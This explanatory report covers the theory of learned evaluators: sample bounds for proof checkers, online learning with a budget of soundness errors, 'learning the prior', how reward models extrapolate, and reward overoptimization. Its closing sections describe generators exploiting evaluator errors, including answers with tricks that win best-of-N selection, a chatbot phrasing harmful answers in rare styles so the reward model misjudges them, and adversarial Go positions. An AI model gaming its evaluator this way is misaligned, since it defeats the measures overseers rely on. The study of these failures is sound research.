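Such mistakes can add up across functions. Suppose 1,000 functions remain, and each wrongly rejects a different 0.1% of the correct solutions. Every one of them is 99.9% accurate on correct solutions, but together they reject everything. The proof must therefore rule out bad *groups* of functions, and there are up to 2^|H| groups. Taking the logarithm of that number gives a sufficient number of examples:

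m ≥ (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(ηε).

For some classes H, the number of examples any method needs grows at least in proportion to |H|. Suppose there is a single problem, and all possible arguments are divided into |H| groups. Each function in H rejects a different group and accepts the rest, and one of these functions is correct. A correct solution shows only that its own group is not the faulty one. After |H|/4 such examples, a checker that accepts half of the correct solutions must accept arguments from many groups that did not appear in the examples. With probability at least one third, one of those groups is the faulty one.

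Far fewer training solutions are needed if H is *intersection-closed*, meaning that for any two functions in H, the function that accepts only what both accept is also in H. Suppose an argument can use 20 rules of inference, some of them invalid, and H contains one function for each subset of the rules. Two functions both accept an argument exactly when it uses only rules that they both allow, and H contains a function that allows exactly those rules. The intersection algorithm then allows only the rules that have appeared in training solutions. Its result belongs to H, so we can count functions instead of groups in the proof, and the number of training solutions needed is logarithmic again.

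These are the costs for a class of 2^20 functions (about a million), with ε = δ = 0.01 and η = 0.1:

| Goal | Each training example | Sufficient number |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on random arguments | An argument with its first faulty step marked | 1,850 |
| Soundness from complete sets of solutions | A problem with all its correct solutions | 1,850 |
| Soundness from single solutions, any class | A problem with one random correct solution | 727 million |
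| Soundness from single solutions, intersection-closed class | A problem with one random correct solution | 18,500 |

The proof for the intersection algorithm requires 727 million examples, and a better method might need fewer. But for the worst classes of this size, no method is reliable with 262,144 examples.

All these guarantees require the problem statements to come from the training distribution, even where the arguments may change in any way. A checker could be sound on 99% of school competition problems and unsound on every research problem. The intersection algorithm is a partial exception, because it never accepts a faulty argument for any problem as long as H contains the correct function. But it may reject every correct solution to unfamiliar problems.

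### Learning from an arbitrary sequence

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption of a fixed distribution. In their *online* setting, problems and arguments arrive one at a time, and an adversary may choose them. For each argument, the checker names the first faulty step or reports that there is none, and an expert then reveals the right answer. Naming a step that comes too late is a soundness error, because the checker has accepted a faulty step, while naming one that comes too early is a completeness error. Their theory bounds the total number of mistakes over a sequence of any length, again assuming that some function in H is always right.

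If both kinds of mistake count equally, the checker can use a majority vote, accepting a step if most of the remaining functions accept it. Whenever the verdict is wrong, at least half of the remaining functions were wrong, and the checker discards them. It never discards the correct function, so it makes at most log₂|H| mistakes. For 2^20 functions, that is at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is and however much the later arguments differ from the earlier ones.

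A checker that must never make a soundness error can accept a step only if all the remaining functions in H accept it. Each mistake may then eliminate only one function, so in the worst case the checker makes |H| − 1 mistakes, or 1,048,575 if H contains 1,048,576 functions.

### A budget for soundness errors

A compromise between these extremes is to minimize the checker's total mistakes while allowing at most k soundness errors.

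We can find the lowest total that a checker can guarantee by drawing the adversary's plan as a tree. Each internal point of the tree is a step for the checker to judge. The adversary makes every judgement a mistake by declaring the step faulty if the checker accepts it and correct if the checker rejects it, and follows a different branch in each case. The adversary has to remain consistent, so for each path through the tree, some function in H must agree with all the adversary's answers along it.

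The *soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension* of H at budget k is the largest m for which the adversary has a tree of this kind where every path with at most k "faulty" answers contains at least m judgements. Balcan and colleagues prove that some checker makes at most k soundness errors and at most m mistakes in total, and that no deterministic checker with the same limit on soundness errors can guarantee fewer total mistakes.

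For example, suppose there are 1,000 possible steps, exactly one of which is faulty, and H contains 1,000 functions that each reject a different step. With a budget of zero, the checker has to reject every step that might be the faulty one. The adversary can present 999 correct steps, and the checker wrongly rejects them all. With a budget of one, the checker can accept everything until the expert reports a faulty step. That single mistake identifies the correct function, so the dimension falls from 999 to 1.

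Other classes gain less from the first few soundness errors. For any class of 2^20 functions, a counting argument in the paper gives these upper limits on the total number of mistakes:

| Soundness errors allowed | Total mistakes at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

For the 20 rules of inference, a checker can avoid all soundness errors without increasing its maximum number of mistakes. It accepts only rules already known to be valid, and each completeness error reveals another valid rule, so it makes at most 20 mistakes. At the other extreme, the paper describes an infinite class of geometric rules in d dimensions for which no finite number of mistakes is enough unless the checker is allowed at least d − 1 soundness errors.

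Developers may prefer to weight each kind of error by how bad it is instead of setting a budget. In the example with 1,000 steps, risking one soundness error is the better policy unless a soundness error is more than 999 times as bad as a completeness error.

### When the mistakes occur

A limit on the total number of mistakes does not determine when they happen. A checker that uses majority voting might judge a million school proofs correctly and then make all 20 of its mistakes on the first 20 research proofs. The example with 1,000 steps is worse, because the checker with a budget of one accepts everything. Its record is perfect until the only faulty step arrives, and it accepts that step too.

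The limit also relies on the expert to correct each mistake, because without corrections the checker could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The expert's answers must also be right. These methods permanently discard any function that contradicts a label, so one wrong label can eliminate the correct function. If the expert were wrong 5% of the time, like Dekoninck and colleagues' judges, the chance that 100 labels are all correct would be 0.6%. *Verify to Amplify* leaves learning from noisy labels as an open question. Its algorithms may also take too long to run in practice.

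### Strengthening a weak generator

Balcan and colleagues can turn a mistake limit, which does not predict when errors will occur, into an error rate if the problems come from a fixed source. They apply this to a generator that is often wrong. Suppose a language model has at least a probability α of writing a correct next step whenever the steps so far are correct. With α = ½ and 20 steps, it might complete a correct argument only about once in a million attempts.

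With a checker, the system can retry each step separately. It samples candidate steps until the checker accepts one, keeps that step and moves on to the next. If too many candidates in a row fail, it stops and outputs "I don't know". With a perfect checker and up to 16 tries per step, the system completes at least 99% of the arguments and never uses more than 320 tries on any argument.

To train the checker, the system runs on random problems while an expert labels the steps, and the checker learns from its mistakes. Each correction changes which steps the checker accepts, and therefore what the generator writes next. The mistake limit still applies because it holds for any sequence of steps. Each correction produces a new version of the checker. The developers then test all the versions on fresh problems and keep one with low error rates.

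Suppose the learning method makes at most M_s soundness errors and M_c completeness errors, and the developers choose a total error rate ε. With high probability, the share of new problems on which the system returns a faulty argument is then at most

ε · M_s/(M_s + M_c).

If M_s = 1, M_c = 99 and ε = 10%, the allowed error rate is 0.1% for soundness errors and 9.9% for completeness errors. Completeness errors can make the system answer "I don't know" but do not directly produce a faulty argument. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training problems grows in proportion to (M_s + M_c)/ε.

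The assumption about the generator is stronger than it may appear, because a true step can still leave the generator with no useful way to continue. The expert must therefore reject steps that make no progress as well as false ones. But the system can combine several generators, and only one of them needs a reasonable chance of success at each step. For example, one might supply the calculus in a proof and another the induction.

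### Why recordings of an expert may not be enough

Recordings of a perfect expert checking the generator's work never show how the generator behaves after a wrongful rejection, because a perfect expert never rejects a correct step. A checker trained on these recordings will sometimes reject a correct step, and the generator may respond with steps unlike any in the recordings. This is a reason to collect fresh labels, even though recordings would be more convenient.

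*Verify to Amplify* gives an example where this causes serious errors. There are n ordinary steps, a fixed share of which are faulty, and a much larger set of special steps, only one of which is faulty. The generator proposes ordinary steps so rarely that most of them are still unlabelled after m recordings. It almost never proposes the faulty special step, except after a wrongful rejection, when it proposes that step half the time.

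A checker trained on the recordings cannot do well here. If it rejects most of the special steps it has not seen, it rejects many correct ones. If it accepts most of them, it will probably accept the faulty one too. Accepting unseen ordinary steps also lets in faulty ones directly. If the checker rejects them instead, it wrongly rejects some correct ones, and the generator then proposes the faulty special step.

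Balcan and colleagues prove that any checker trained on m recordings has either a completeness error of at least 3/64 (about 5%) or a soundness error of at least a constant times n/m. Interactive training reduces the soundness error to about 1/m and the completeness error to about n/m, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its advantage in soundness therefore grows with n, which is proportional to the VC dimension of the class.

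The generator in this proof is contrived, and the constant is small. If a third of the ordinary steps are faulty, the minimum soundness error is n/(1,024m). The theorem shows that recordings can be much worse than interaction, but not how often this happens with real language models.

Stored data can still be enough if each problem has only a few correct solutions and the data includes all of them. A computer can then label any new step by checking whether it continues one of those solutions. The expert doesn't have to be present, but training is still interactive because the labelled steps come from the generator's interaction with the current checker.

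### Fresh labels in current training methods

Developers of language models already use versions of this idea, as Shao and colleagues did when they retrained their proof checker. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes AgentPRM, which alternates between training a process reward model on the current generator's attempts and training the generator to score well on that model. A process reward model scores each step of a chain of reasoning or actions. In one test with only 10,000 training attempts, the reward model's scores kept rising while the generator's real success rate peaked and then fell. Labels on the current generator's attempts are therefore not enough if there are too few of them, or if the generator changes too much before the next round.

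Labelling every step by hand takes a lot of work. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes PRIME, a method that grades only the outcomes of the current generator's attempts and derives scores for each step from those grades. This makes fresh labels easy to get when a program can check the final answer, but it helps less with a research proof that has no known answer to check against.

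Leaving the evaluator unchanged also has risks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training against a fixed, imperfect verifier and finds conditions under which the verifier's reward rises while correctness falls. The same happened in an experiment with a language model.

### "Learning the prior"

Fresh labels require someone who can judge the new candidates, and for forecasts or untested research ideas there may be no such person. In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to produce labels in these cases. His example uses forecasting questions from past years, whose outcomes are known, and questions about the coming years.

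If people could forecast well unaided, they could answer a random sample of the new questions. A model trained on their answers would only have to imitate them on more questions from the same source. But people may first need to learn from the past questions, and there may be too many of those for anyone to study.

Christiano's solution is to express the lessons of the past data as an explicit hypothesis, Z. This might be a few pages of assumptions, trends and estimates. A computer searches for the Z that maximises

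log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over past questions x and their outcomes y. Prior(Z) is the probability that a person gives to Z before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who takes Z as true would give to outcome y. Asking people for every number would be too slow, so models learn to predict their judgements. People then use the best Z to answer a random sample of the new questions, and a final model trains on those answers.

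The purpose is for human judgement, rather than a network's inductive biases, to determine how lessons from old cases extend to new ones. In the earlier example of polished training proofs, "polished proofs are valid" and "proofs are valid if every step follows" fit the data equally well. People would find the first claim much less plausible, so the search would select the second.

However, enough data can outweigh a person's doubts about a rule. Suppose the wrong rule, the one about polish, is easier to apply, so people using it give the correct label a probability of 99%, compared with 98% for people using the right rule. Over 1,000 examples, the correct labels are then about 26,000 times as probable under the wrong rule. The search chooses the right rule only if people considered it more than about 26,000 times as plausible at the start.

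In the post's comments, ESRogs asked whether the proposal just moves the problem to the final model, whose inductive biases also affect how it imitates people. Christiano replied that people can label as many random samples of the new questions as needed, so the final model doesn't have to extrapolate to a different distribution.

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that a model could still fail on rare occasions. Suppose it trains on N answers and then answers 10N questions in use, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer each time. The chance that it gives no catastrophic answers in training is about 90%, and the chance that it gives at least one in use is about 63%. Christiano agreed that the method limits only average error, and that rare failures need a separate remedy.

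### Who judges the hypotheses?

The search for Z may produce hypotheses unlike any that people have judged. The models that predict people's judgements could then be wrong, like any other evaluator outside its training data. Christiano's proposal therefore trains these models during the search, using people's judgements of the current hypotheses as fresh labels. This works only if people can judge the new hypotheses well. If they overrate some kinds of hypothesis, the search will tend to find those.

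Judging Z becomes harder as it gets larger. Christiano wrote in the comments that Z would probably need to be about as large as the parameters of a neural network trained on the same data, because it has to contain as much knowledge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that people can examine only a small part of a Z that large at a time, while Prior(Z) depends on whether all its claims are true together. If Z contained 1,000 independent claims, each with a 99% probability of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be about 1 in 23,000.

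Real claims depend on one another, and checking them in pairs may not reveal how. The *Notes* show this with three claims about the roll of a four-sided die: that it is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of these are true together a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If we replace the last claim with "2 or 3", any two are still true together a quarter of the time, but all three never are. Someone who knew only the probabilities for single claims and pairs could not tell the two cases apart.

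Christiano suggested that AI assistants could help people judge a large Z, for instance by debating its claims in front of them. A commenter, jon_crescent, objected that the assistants are learned models too, so they would also have to work on unfamiliar cases. Christiano answered that developers should train the assistants on both the old and the new questions, and never rely on training on the old ones alone.

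Christiano argued that people would not overlook parts of Z that matter only for new questions. A model trained to help assess Z would have an incentive to point out any part that the old questions never use, as evidence that Z is needlessly complicated. This argument assumes that the model can find such parts and that people will understand the objection.

Christiano had also become less optimistic about using a model to present a Z too large to read. Z would probably have to resemble the network's own parameters, and finding a version that people could reason with seemed very hard. According to the *Notes*, Beth Barnes, who also worked on the proposal, said in an interview that they had no version that seemed likely to work, although the general direction looked right.

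## Does a richer set of possible functions extrapolate worse?

The VC dimension of a class of evaluators can't be used to predict how well they will extrapolate, because it measures only how many ways the class can label some set of candidates, wherever those candidates lie. A class with a higher VC dimension does need more training examples, which seems to support the view, held by many people, that a more complex evaluator will make larger errors far from its training data. For example, a polynomial with many terms can pass through every training point and then swing wildly just beyond them, which a straight line cannot do.

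### A simple class that fails and a complex one that works

Suppose a class contains only two functions, the correct rule for judging proofs and the earlier XOR rule, which reverses the verdict on long proofs. Training on short proofs cannot distinguish them, yet the class has a VC dimension of 1, the lowest possible for any class with more than one function. The dimension is 1 because the class can label a single long proof either way, but labelling two proofs in every possible way would take four functions.

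Now suppose each candidate is a list of n numbers, x, and a rule accepts it if the weighted sum w·x is positive. These rules are the halfspaces through the origin, and their VC dimension is n. Let n be 1,000, with training candidates spread evenly through a ball of radius 1 and target candidates spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1,000. Training never produces a target candidate, so the weight ratio is 0.

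Yet the error rate is the same on the sphere as in the ball. Moving a candidate 1,000 times further out multiplies w·x by 1,000 and leaves its sign unchanged, so only the candidate's direction matters. If the learned weights point at an angle θ from the correct ones, the two rules disagree on a fraction θ/π of directions at any distance. By Blumer and colleagues' formula, about 8.3 million examples give 99% confidence that the error is at most 1% in the ball, and therefore on the sphere too. This assumes that the target directions are evenly spread; if they all lay between the learned boundary and the correct one, every verdict would be wrong.

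A small addition to the class can also spoil the result. Take two measurements, x1 and x2, and suppose the correct rule accepts a candidate when x2 is positive. If the weighted sum may also include x1², the VC dimension rises only from 2 to 3, but the class now contains the rule "accept if x2 + 0.001·x1² is positive". This rule misclassifies about 0.02% of candidates on a training disc of radius 1, so 1,000 examples would probably not expose it. It misclassifies about 21% on a circle of radius 1,000.

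### What decides the error far away

The size of the class matters less than how much the functions that fit the training data disagree on the target. In the two-function class they disagree about every long proof, while halfspaces that nearly agree in the ball also nearly agree on the sphere. The discrepancy reflects this difference and is maximal for the two-function class and zero for the halfspaces.

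The common belief that a richer class of functions extrapolates worse is partly right, because adding functions to a class can never reduce the worst target error among those that fit the data. But this applies only when the larger class contains the smaller one, and it describes the worst function that training could return, which may not be the one it does return.

Extrapolation therefore also depends on which of those functions the training method prefers. Let x1 be 1 for a valid proof and −1 for a faulty one, and let x2 be 1 for a long proof and 0 for a short one. An evaluator computes w1x1 + w2x2 and accepts the proof if the result is positive. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to its feature, so if every training proof is short, w2 keeps its starting value. If w2 starts at 0, the evaluator ignores length and judges long proofs correctly.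 If w2 starts at 5 and training raises w1 only to 3, the evaluator accepts every long proof, including faulty ones. The function class, the data and the verdicts on short proofs are the same in both cases.

Researchers call it *underspecification* when training can return many evaluators that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues popularised the term in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They found that networks differing only in the random numbers used in training could do equally well on a standard test but differ on new kinds of input. The census models that Aaronson and colleagues trained with 164 and 702 columns are similar, because only data from Texas could distinguish them.

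### Complexity feature by feature

An evaluator can depend on some features in a simple way and on others in a complicated way. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, studied scores of the form f(x) + g(y), where f comes from a simple class and g from a richer one. For a proof, x might be its length and y its content. They assume the correct score also has this form, and that training minimises the average squared error on the training sample.

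Let ν_xy be the largest factor by which any combination of x and y is more common in the target than in training, and let ν_y be the same factor for y alone. The standard bound multiplies the whole training-distribution error, R, by ν_xy. Simchowitz and colleagues prove instead that

target error ≤ 2(ν_xy·R_f + ν_y·R),

where R_f is the part of the error that comes from f. Suppose the lengths of proofs change a lot and their content changes little, so that ν_xy is 100 and ν_y is 2. If R is 0.01 and R_f is 0.0001, the standard bound is 1 and the new one is 0.06.

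R_f can be this small even while the model is still learning g, the complicated part, because it learns f, the simple part, faster. The richness of g's class affects R_f only through the square of the rate at which the model learns g. If that rate is n^(−1/4), then with 10,000 examples the error in g is about 0.1, but it adds only about 0.01 to R_f, ignoring constants.

The theorem also requires g's class to be rich enough. When x and y are correlated in training, f may fit part of what g should fit, and g's class must contain a function that compensates. A smaller class might lack such a function, and the guarantee would then fail. The basic bound is also useless if some of the target's combinations of x and y never occur in training, although a refined version for linear f can cover some new values of x.

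In experiments, Simchowitz and colleagues counted a feature as simpler if networks made fewer errors on a task involving it when the training and test data came from the same distribution. In photographs of birds, the background was simpler than the type of bird. A network trained to recognise the type lost less accuracy when the mix of backgrounds changed than when the mix of birds did. A simulated robot arm trained on 1,000 demonstrations coped better with changes in an object's mass, the simpler feature, than with changes in the damping of its own joints. These tests compare two features within one model, so they don't show that a simpler model would do better overall.

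### Large networks

For large neural networks, VC bounds guarantee little even when there is no shift. If a network can fit its m training examples whatever their labels are, it shatters them, so its VC dimension d is at least m. For an error of one half, Blumer and colleagues' formula requires about 75d examples. The developer would need at least about 75 times as many examples as they have to guarantee that the network does no worse than a coin toss. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, that such bounds can be valid but numerically loose for networks that fit their data perfectly.

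The bound is loose because it has to cover every function that fits the data, including those that training would hardly ever return. The training method can make a large difference to accuracy even when the network stays the same. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used three methods to train a network with 4 billion parameters to pick the better of two stories. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was 60.0% before training and 60.7%, 64.7% or 83.2% afterwards, depending on the method.

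The form of a network can also limit how it behaves far from its data, whatever its size. Many simple networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Along any straight path away from the training data, each unit's output eventually stays positive or stays zero, and from then on the network's output follows a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) that networks of this kind, when trained by gradient descent, settle into such a line soon after leaving the training data, so they can continue a straight trend but not a curved one.

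Kang, Setlur and colleagues found a different pattern in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* (2023). As images and texts became less like the training data, the networks' predictions often moved towards a constant, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. If a proof checker trained on equal numbers of valid and faulty proofs behaved this way, it would give every unfamiliar proof about a 50% probability of being valid. Those scores would be uninformative, but a developer could at least recognise the pattern.

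### Two nearly identical reward models

Reward models provide a good test of how much the training method's preference matters, because developers can build two kinds from the same language model, with the same data and the same measure of training error. An *explicit* reward model takes the network's internal features for a prompt x and response y, written h(x, y), and computes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = u·h(x, y).

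An *implicit* reward model uses the probability π(y|x) that the trained language model would write y in reply to x, and compares it with the probability before training:

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where β is a fixed number. Direct preference optimisation, a popular way to train language models on preferences, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that explicit and implicit reward models did about equally well on data similar to their training data. The explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons there, and in over 90% on data from other sources. Across five distribution shifts, the implicit models' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

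Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to a common explanation of why implicit models extrapolate worse. Such a model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ even if training multiplies the probability of writing a correct answer by no more than e^(δ/β). For a margin equal to β, that factor is about 2.7, so a language model that wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts before training might still do so fewer than three times in a billion afterwards.

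They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the goal is to find a route through a network of ten points that visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but it never produced a correct route itself.

### Why implicit models follow surface wording

Razin and colleagues traced the difference to how one training step changes the scores of other responses. To keep the mathematics simple, they assumed that training changes only the final layer and leaves the internal features fixed. Suppose the step uses a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The explicit score of some other response ȳ to a prompt x̄ then changes in proportion to

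h(x̄, ȳ)·(h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)).

The score rises if the features of ȳ are more similar to those of the preferred response than to those of the rejected one. These features largely encode meaning, so the score of a paraphrase of a good answer also rises.

For an implicit model, the change depends on the *tokens*, the words or parts of words that the language model writes. Each pair of tokens from the two responses has its own coefficient, which is positive if the tokens are the same and can be negative if they differ. Suppose that at some point in both responses, the language model assigns "yes" and "certainly" a probability of ½ each. The coefficient is then +½ if both responses use the same word and −½ if they use different ones. Training that raises the score of "yes" can therefore lower the score of "certainly", because their probabilities must sum to 1.

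In the simplest case, where every response is a single token, Razin and colleagues proved that an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% throughout training. Each token has its own weights in the final layer, and the weights of a token that never appears as a response get no updates, like w2 in the earlier example. An explicit model uses the same weights for all responses. The *maximum-margin* rule separates the training pairs by the widest gap, and the explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that this rule ranks correctly.

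The implicit model also has more freedom in this case. With 2,000 internal features and 100,000 possible tokens, it adjusts 200 million weights, while the explicit model adjusts 2,000. Some settings of the implicit model's weights would rank the unseen tokens correctly, and it fails because nothing in training moves it towards them. Its failure is therefore not clear evidence that a richer set of functions extrapolates worse.

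### The experiments

Razin and colleagues first trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The preferred responses ended in words like "yes" and "sure", and the rejected ones in "no" or "never". Both kinds of model were right every time on these responses. On paraphrases such as "certainly" and "not really", the explicit models were always right, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the wrong answer. These results are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

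They then used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and more realistic data, either 2,000 pairs of chat responses or 1,000 pairs of mathematical solutions. The table gives average accuracy:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
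| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, different source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did much better than the implicit ones when only the wording changed, but had no such advantage when the subject changed. After training on chat, the implicit models did better on code and on one of the two mathematics tests, and tied on the other. This does not contradict Lin and colleagues, who tested chat, instructions and summaries but not code or reasoning. After training on mathematics, both kinds of model did slightly worse than chance on chat.

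The pattern held after changing the learning rate or β, removing π_ref from the implicit score, or letting the explicit model use its features from every point in the response. The theory explains why implicit models do badly on new wording, but Razin and colleagues leave open why these models sometimes do better on new subjects.

### Do larger evaluators transfer better?

In recent experiments, larger evaluators have usually transferred better than smaller ones, though the gains are uneven. A larger network can compute more functions, so the larger evaluators would have transferred worse if a richer set of functions were enough to harm transfer. However, larger language models have also usually learned better features from their earlier training, so these experiments do not isolate the effect of the richer set.

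*WorldPM* (2025) describes evaluators with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, trained on 15 million preferences from public forums. Larger models were steadily better at spotting deceptive features in responses. On questions with definite answers, only the larger models improved. On matters of taste, size made no consistent difference, which is unsurprising if the raters disagree, because there is then no common standard for a larger model to learn.

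*SoliReward* (2025) tests evaluators of generated video. Increasing their size to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy by up to 5 points on unfamiliar data, but only modestly on familiar data. Going from 8 to 14 billion added little, and the gap between the scores of good and bad videos shrank on unfamiliar data. The paper suggests that the largest model had too little training data and may have overfitted. *RewardDance* (2025) compares evaluators of images and video with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Their accuracy on familiar data did not rise consistently with size, but generators trained against the larger evaluators produced better results. In both cases, testing only on familiar data would have understated the benefit of larger evaluators.

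Larger models can still rely on a misleading shortcut in their training data. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) examines evaluators that should consider text and images together but can often get the right answer from one of them alone. Versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did badly on the hardest distribution shifts. Giving less weight in training to examples solvable by the shortcut raised average accuracy on unfamiliar data by 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively, so the largest model gained the most.

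Suitable training can also make up for a large difference in size. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of how well evaluators handle varied preferences, a general language model with 235 billion parameters chose the better response 69.8% of the time, only 3 points above a specialised evaluator with 7 billion. One of Liu and colleagues' reward models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.0% and ranked responses far more consistently.

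Training data matters too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) compares reward models trained on different collections and tested on the same one. Accuracy depended on how well the training comparisons covered those in the test, and on how far apart the model learned to score good and bad responses. The collection with the best coverage did not produce the most accurate model, because another led to much larger gaps in score.

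Raychev and colleagues tested how a judge's size matters when the distribution it scores keeps shifting. They used judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to train 4-billion-parameter models to write stories, so the stories being judged changed during training. Among judges that gave a verdict without writing out their reasoning, larger ones produced better writers, even beyond the writer's own size. Judges trained to reason first were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, yet they produced the worse writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. The study measured the writers' quality with another learned evaluator, which had 32 billion parameters and agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. Nobody had checked whether it agreed with readers on the trained models' stories, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was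 inconclusive.

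## Does searching for high scores break the evaluator?

An evaluator's average error is a poor guide to its error on the candidate it scores highest. Choosing by score favors candidates the evaluator overrates, even within the training distribution, as the earlier example of retrying a rejected proof showed. The overestimate tends to grow as the search becomes more intensive. Whether the chosen candidates also get worse depends on the kinds of error the evaluator makes.

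### Why the highest scorer is usually overrated

Suppose the quality of a language model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an evaluator's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. An answer picked at random has an expected error of zero. Best-of-N selection returns the highest-scoring of N answers, and a very high score usually requires both a good answer and a large positive error. Because quality and error have the same variance, each accounts for half of the winner's score on average.

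Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When quality and error are independent and normal, an answer with score s has an expected quality of

average quality + (s − average score) × Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)),

where Var is the variance. The last fraction is ½ in the example, and would be 80% if the error's variance were only ¼.

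With 100 answers, the winner has an expected score of 3.55 and an expected quality of 1.77. The search is still worthwhile, since a random answer has an expected quality of 0, but a perfect evaluator would find an answer with an expected quality of 2.51. Halving every score would remove the overestimate but not change the ranking, so the same answer would win.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that earns it a score of 10, although its true quality is −2. A test on 300 random answers has a 74% chance of including no such answer. Best-of-N selection almost always picks one if the N answers include it, because ordinary answers almost never score that high.

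| N | Winner's score, no tricks | Winner's quality, no tricks | Winner's quality, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

When the evaluator's errors are only ordinary noise, more search always helps, though by less and less. If the search can also find hypotheses that fool the evaluator, quality rises at first and then collapses. Both are forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues call the first form "regressional" and the second "extremal", because the search has gone beyond the region where the patterns learned in training hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, an evaluator may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

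### How accurate is accurate enough?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out how low an evaluator's error must be before a generator can safely maximise the evaluator's score. The generator chooses an action in each situation it meets. For a chatbot, the situation is a prompt and the action is a response. We call each pairing of a situation with an action a case.

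The evaluator's error is the average difference between its scores and the true ones on the training distribution, as a fraction of the range of true scores. The generator's *regret* measures how far it falls short of the best possible generator, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. A training distribution is *safe* if, for every evaluator with an error of at most ε, any generator that maximises the evaluator's score has a regret below a given limit L. Otherwise it allows an *error-regret mismatch*, in which the evaluator is accurate on average but a generator that maximises its score has high regret.

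Their first theorem is encouraging. If the training distribution gives every possible case a positive probability, then for any L above zero there is an ε small enough to make it safe. As the average error shrinks towards zero, the error on each single case must shrink too, and eventually the highest-scoring generator is also a good one. A sufficient condition is

ε < (c/√2) × (probability of the rarest case) × L.

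Here c is the amount by which the generator's choices can change its average reward, divided by the full range of rewards, so it is at most 1. Fluri and colleagues show that this condition is within a factor of √2 of the best possible. If the rarest case has a probability of one in a million and we accept a regret of 10%, ε must be below about 7 in 100 million. For an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, confirming such a low error with 99% confidence would take about 65 million test examples with no mistakes. A language model's rarest response is far less likely than one in a million, so ε would have to be even smaller.

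The tolerance depends on the rarest case because an evaluator can be completely wrong about that case while barely raising its average error. Suppose some bad generator, with a regret of at least L, produces only cases that together make up less than ε of the training distribution. An evaluator that gives all these cases the top score and is right about everything else has an average error below ε, but it gives the bad generator the highest possible score.

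Every training distribution is unsafe when there are at least 1/ε bad generators and no two of them ever produce the same case. Their shares of the training distribution add up to at most 1, so at least one share is no more than ε. For an error of 1%, a hundred such generators are enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that can phrase the same harmful answer in many styles, such as different languages, or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be rare, however developers spread their training examples.

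Developers often penalise a generator for moving away from a *reference* model, usually the language model they started with. Fluri and colleagues prove that the penalised generator does better than the reference model if the evaluator's error is low enough. But for any fixed error, penalised training can still end in high regret if the reference model gives a low enough probability to some bad response to each prompt. Language models are likely to meet this condition because they give most possible responses a tiny probability.

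The paper acknowledges that these are worst-case results. A distribution counts as unsafe if it allows a single bad evaluator, even one that training would almost never produce. Deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and the paper leaves open how many real failures its theory explains. It also gives an exact test for safe distributions, but the test requires knowing the true reward, so it is useful only in small artificial problems.

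Go shows that a search can find rare failures that nobody planted. Go programs use learned evaluators of board positions, trained on huge numbers of games that the programs play against themselves. Programs stronger than any human have still lost to opponents who steered them into positions unlike those in their training games, including opponents who would have had no chance in an ordinary game. These opponents needed to find only one kind of position that the programs misjudged.

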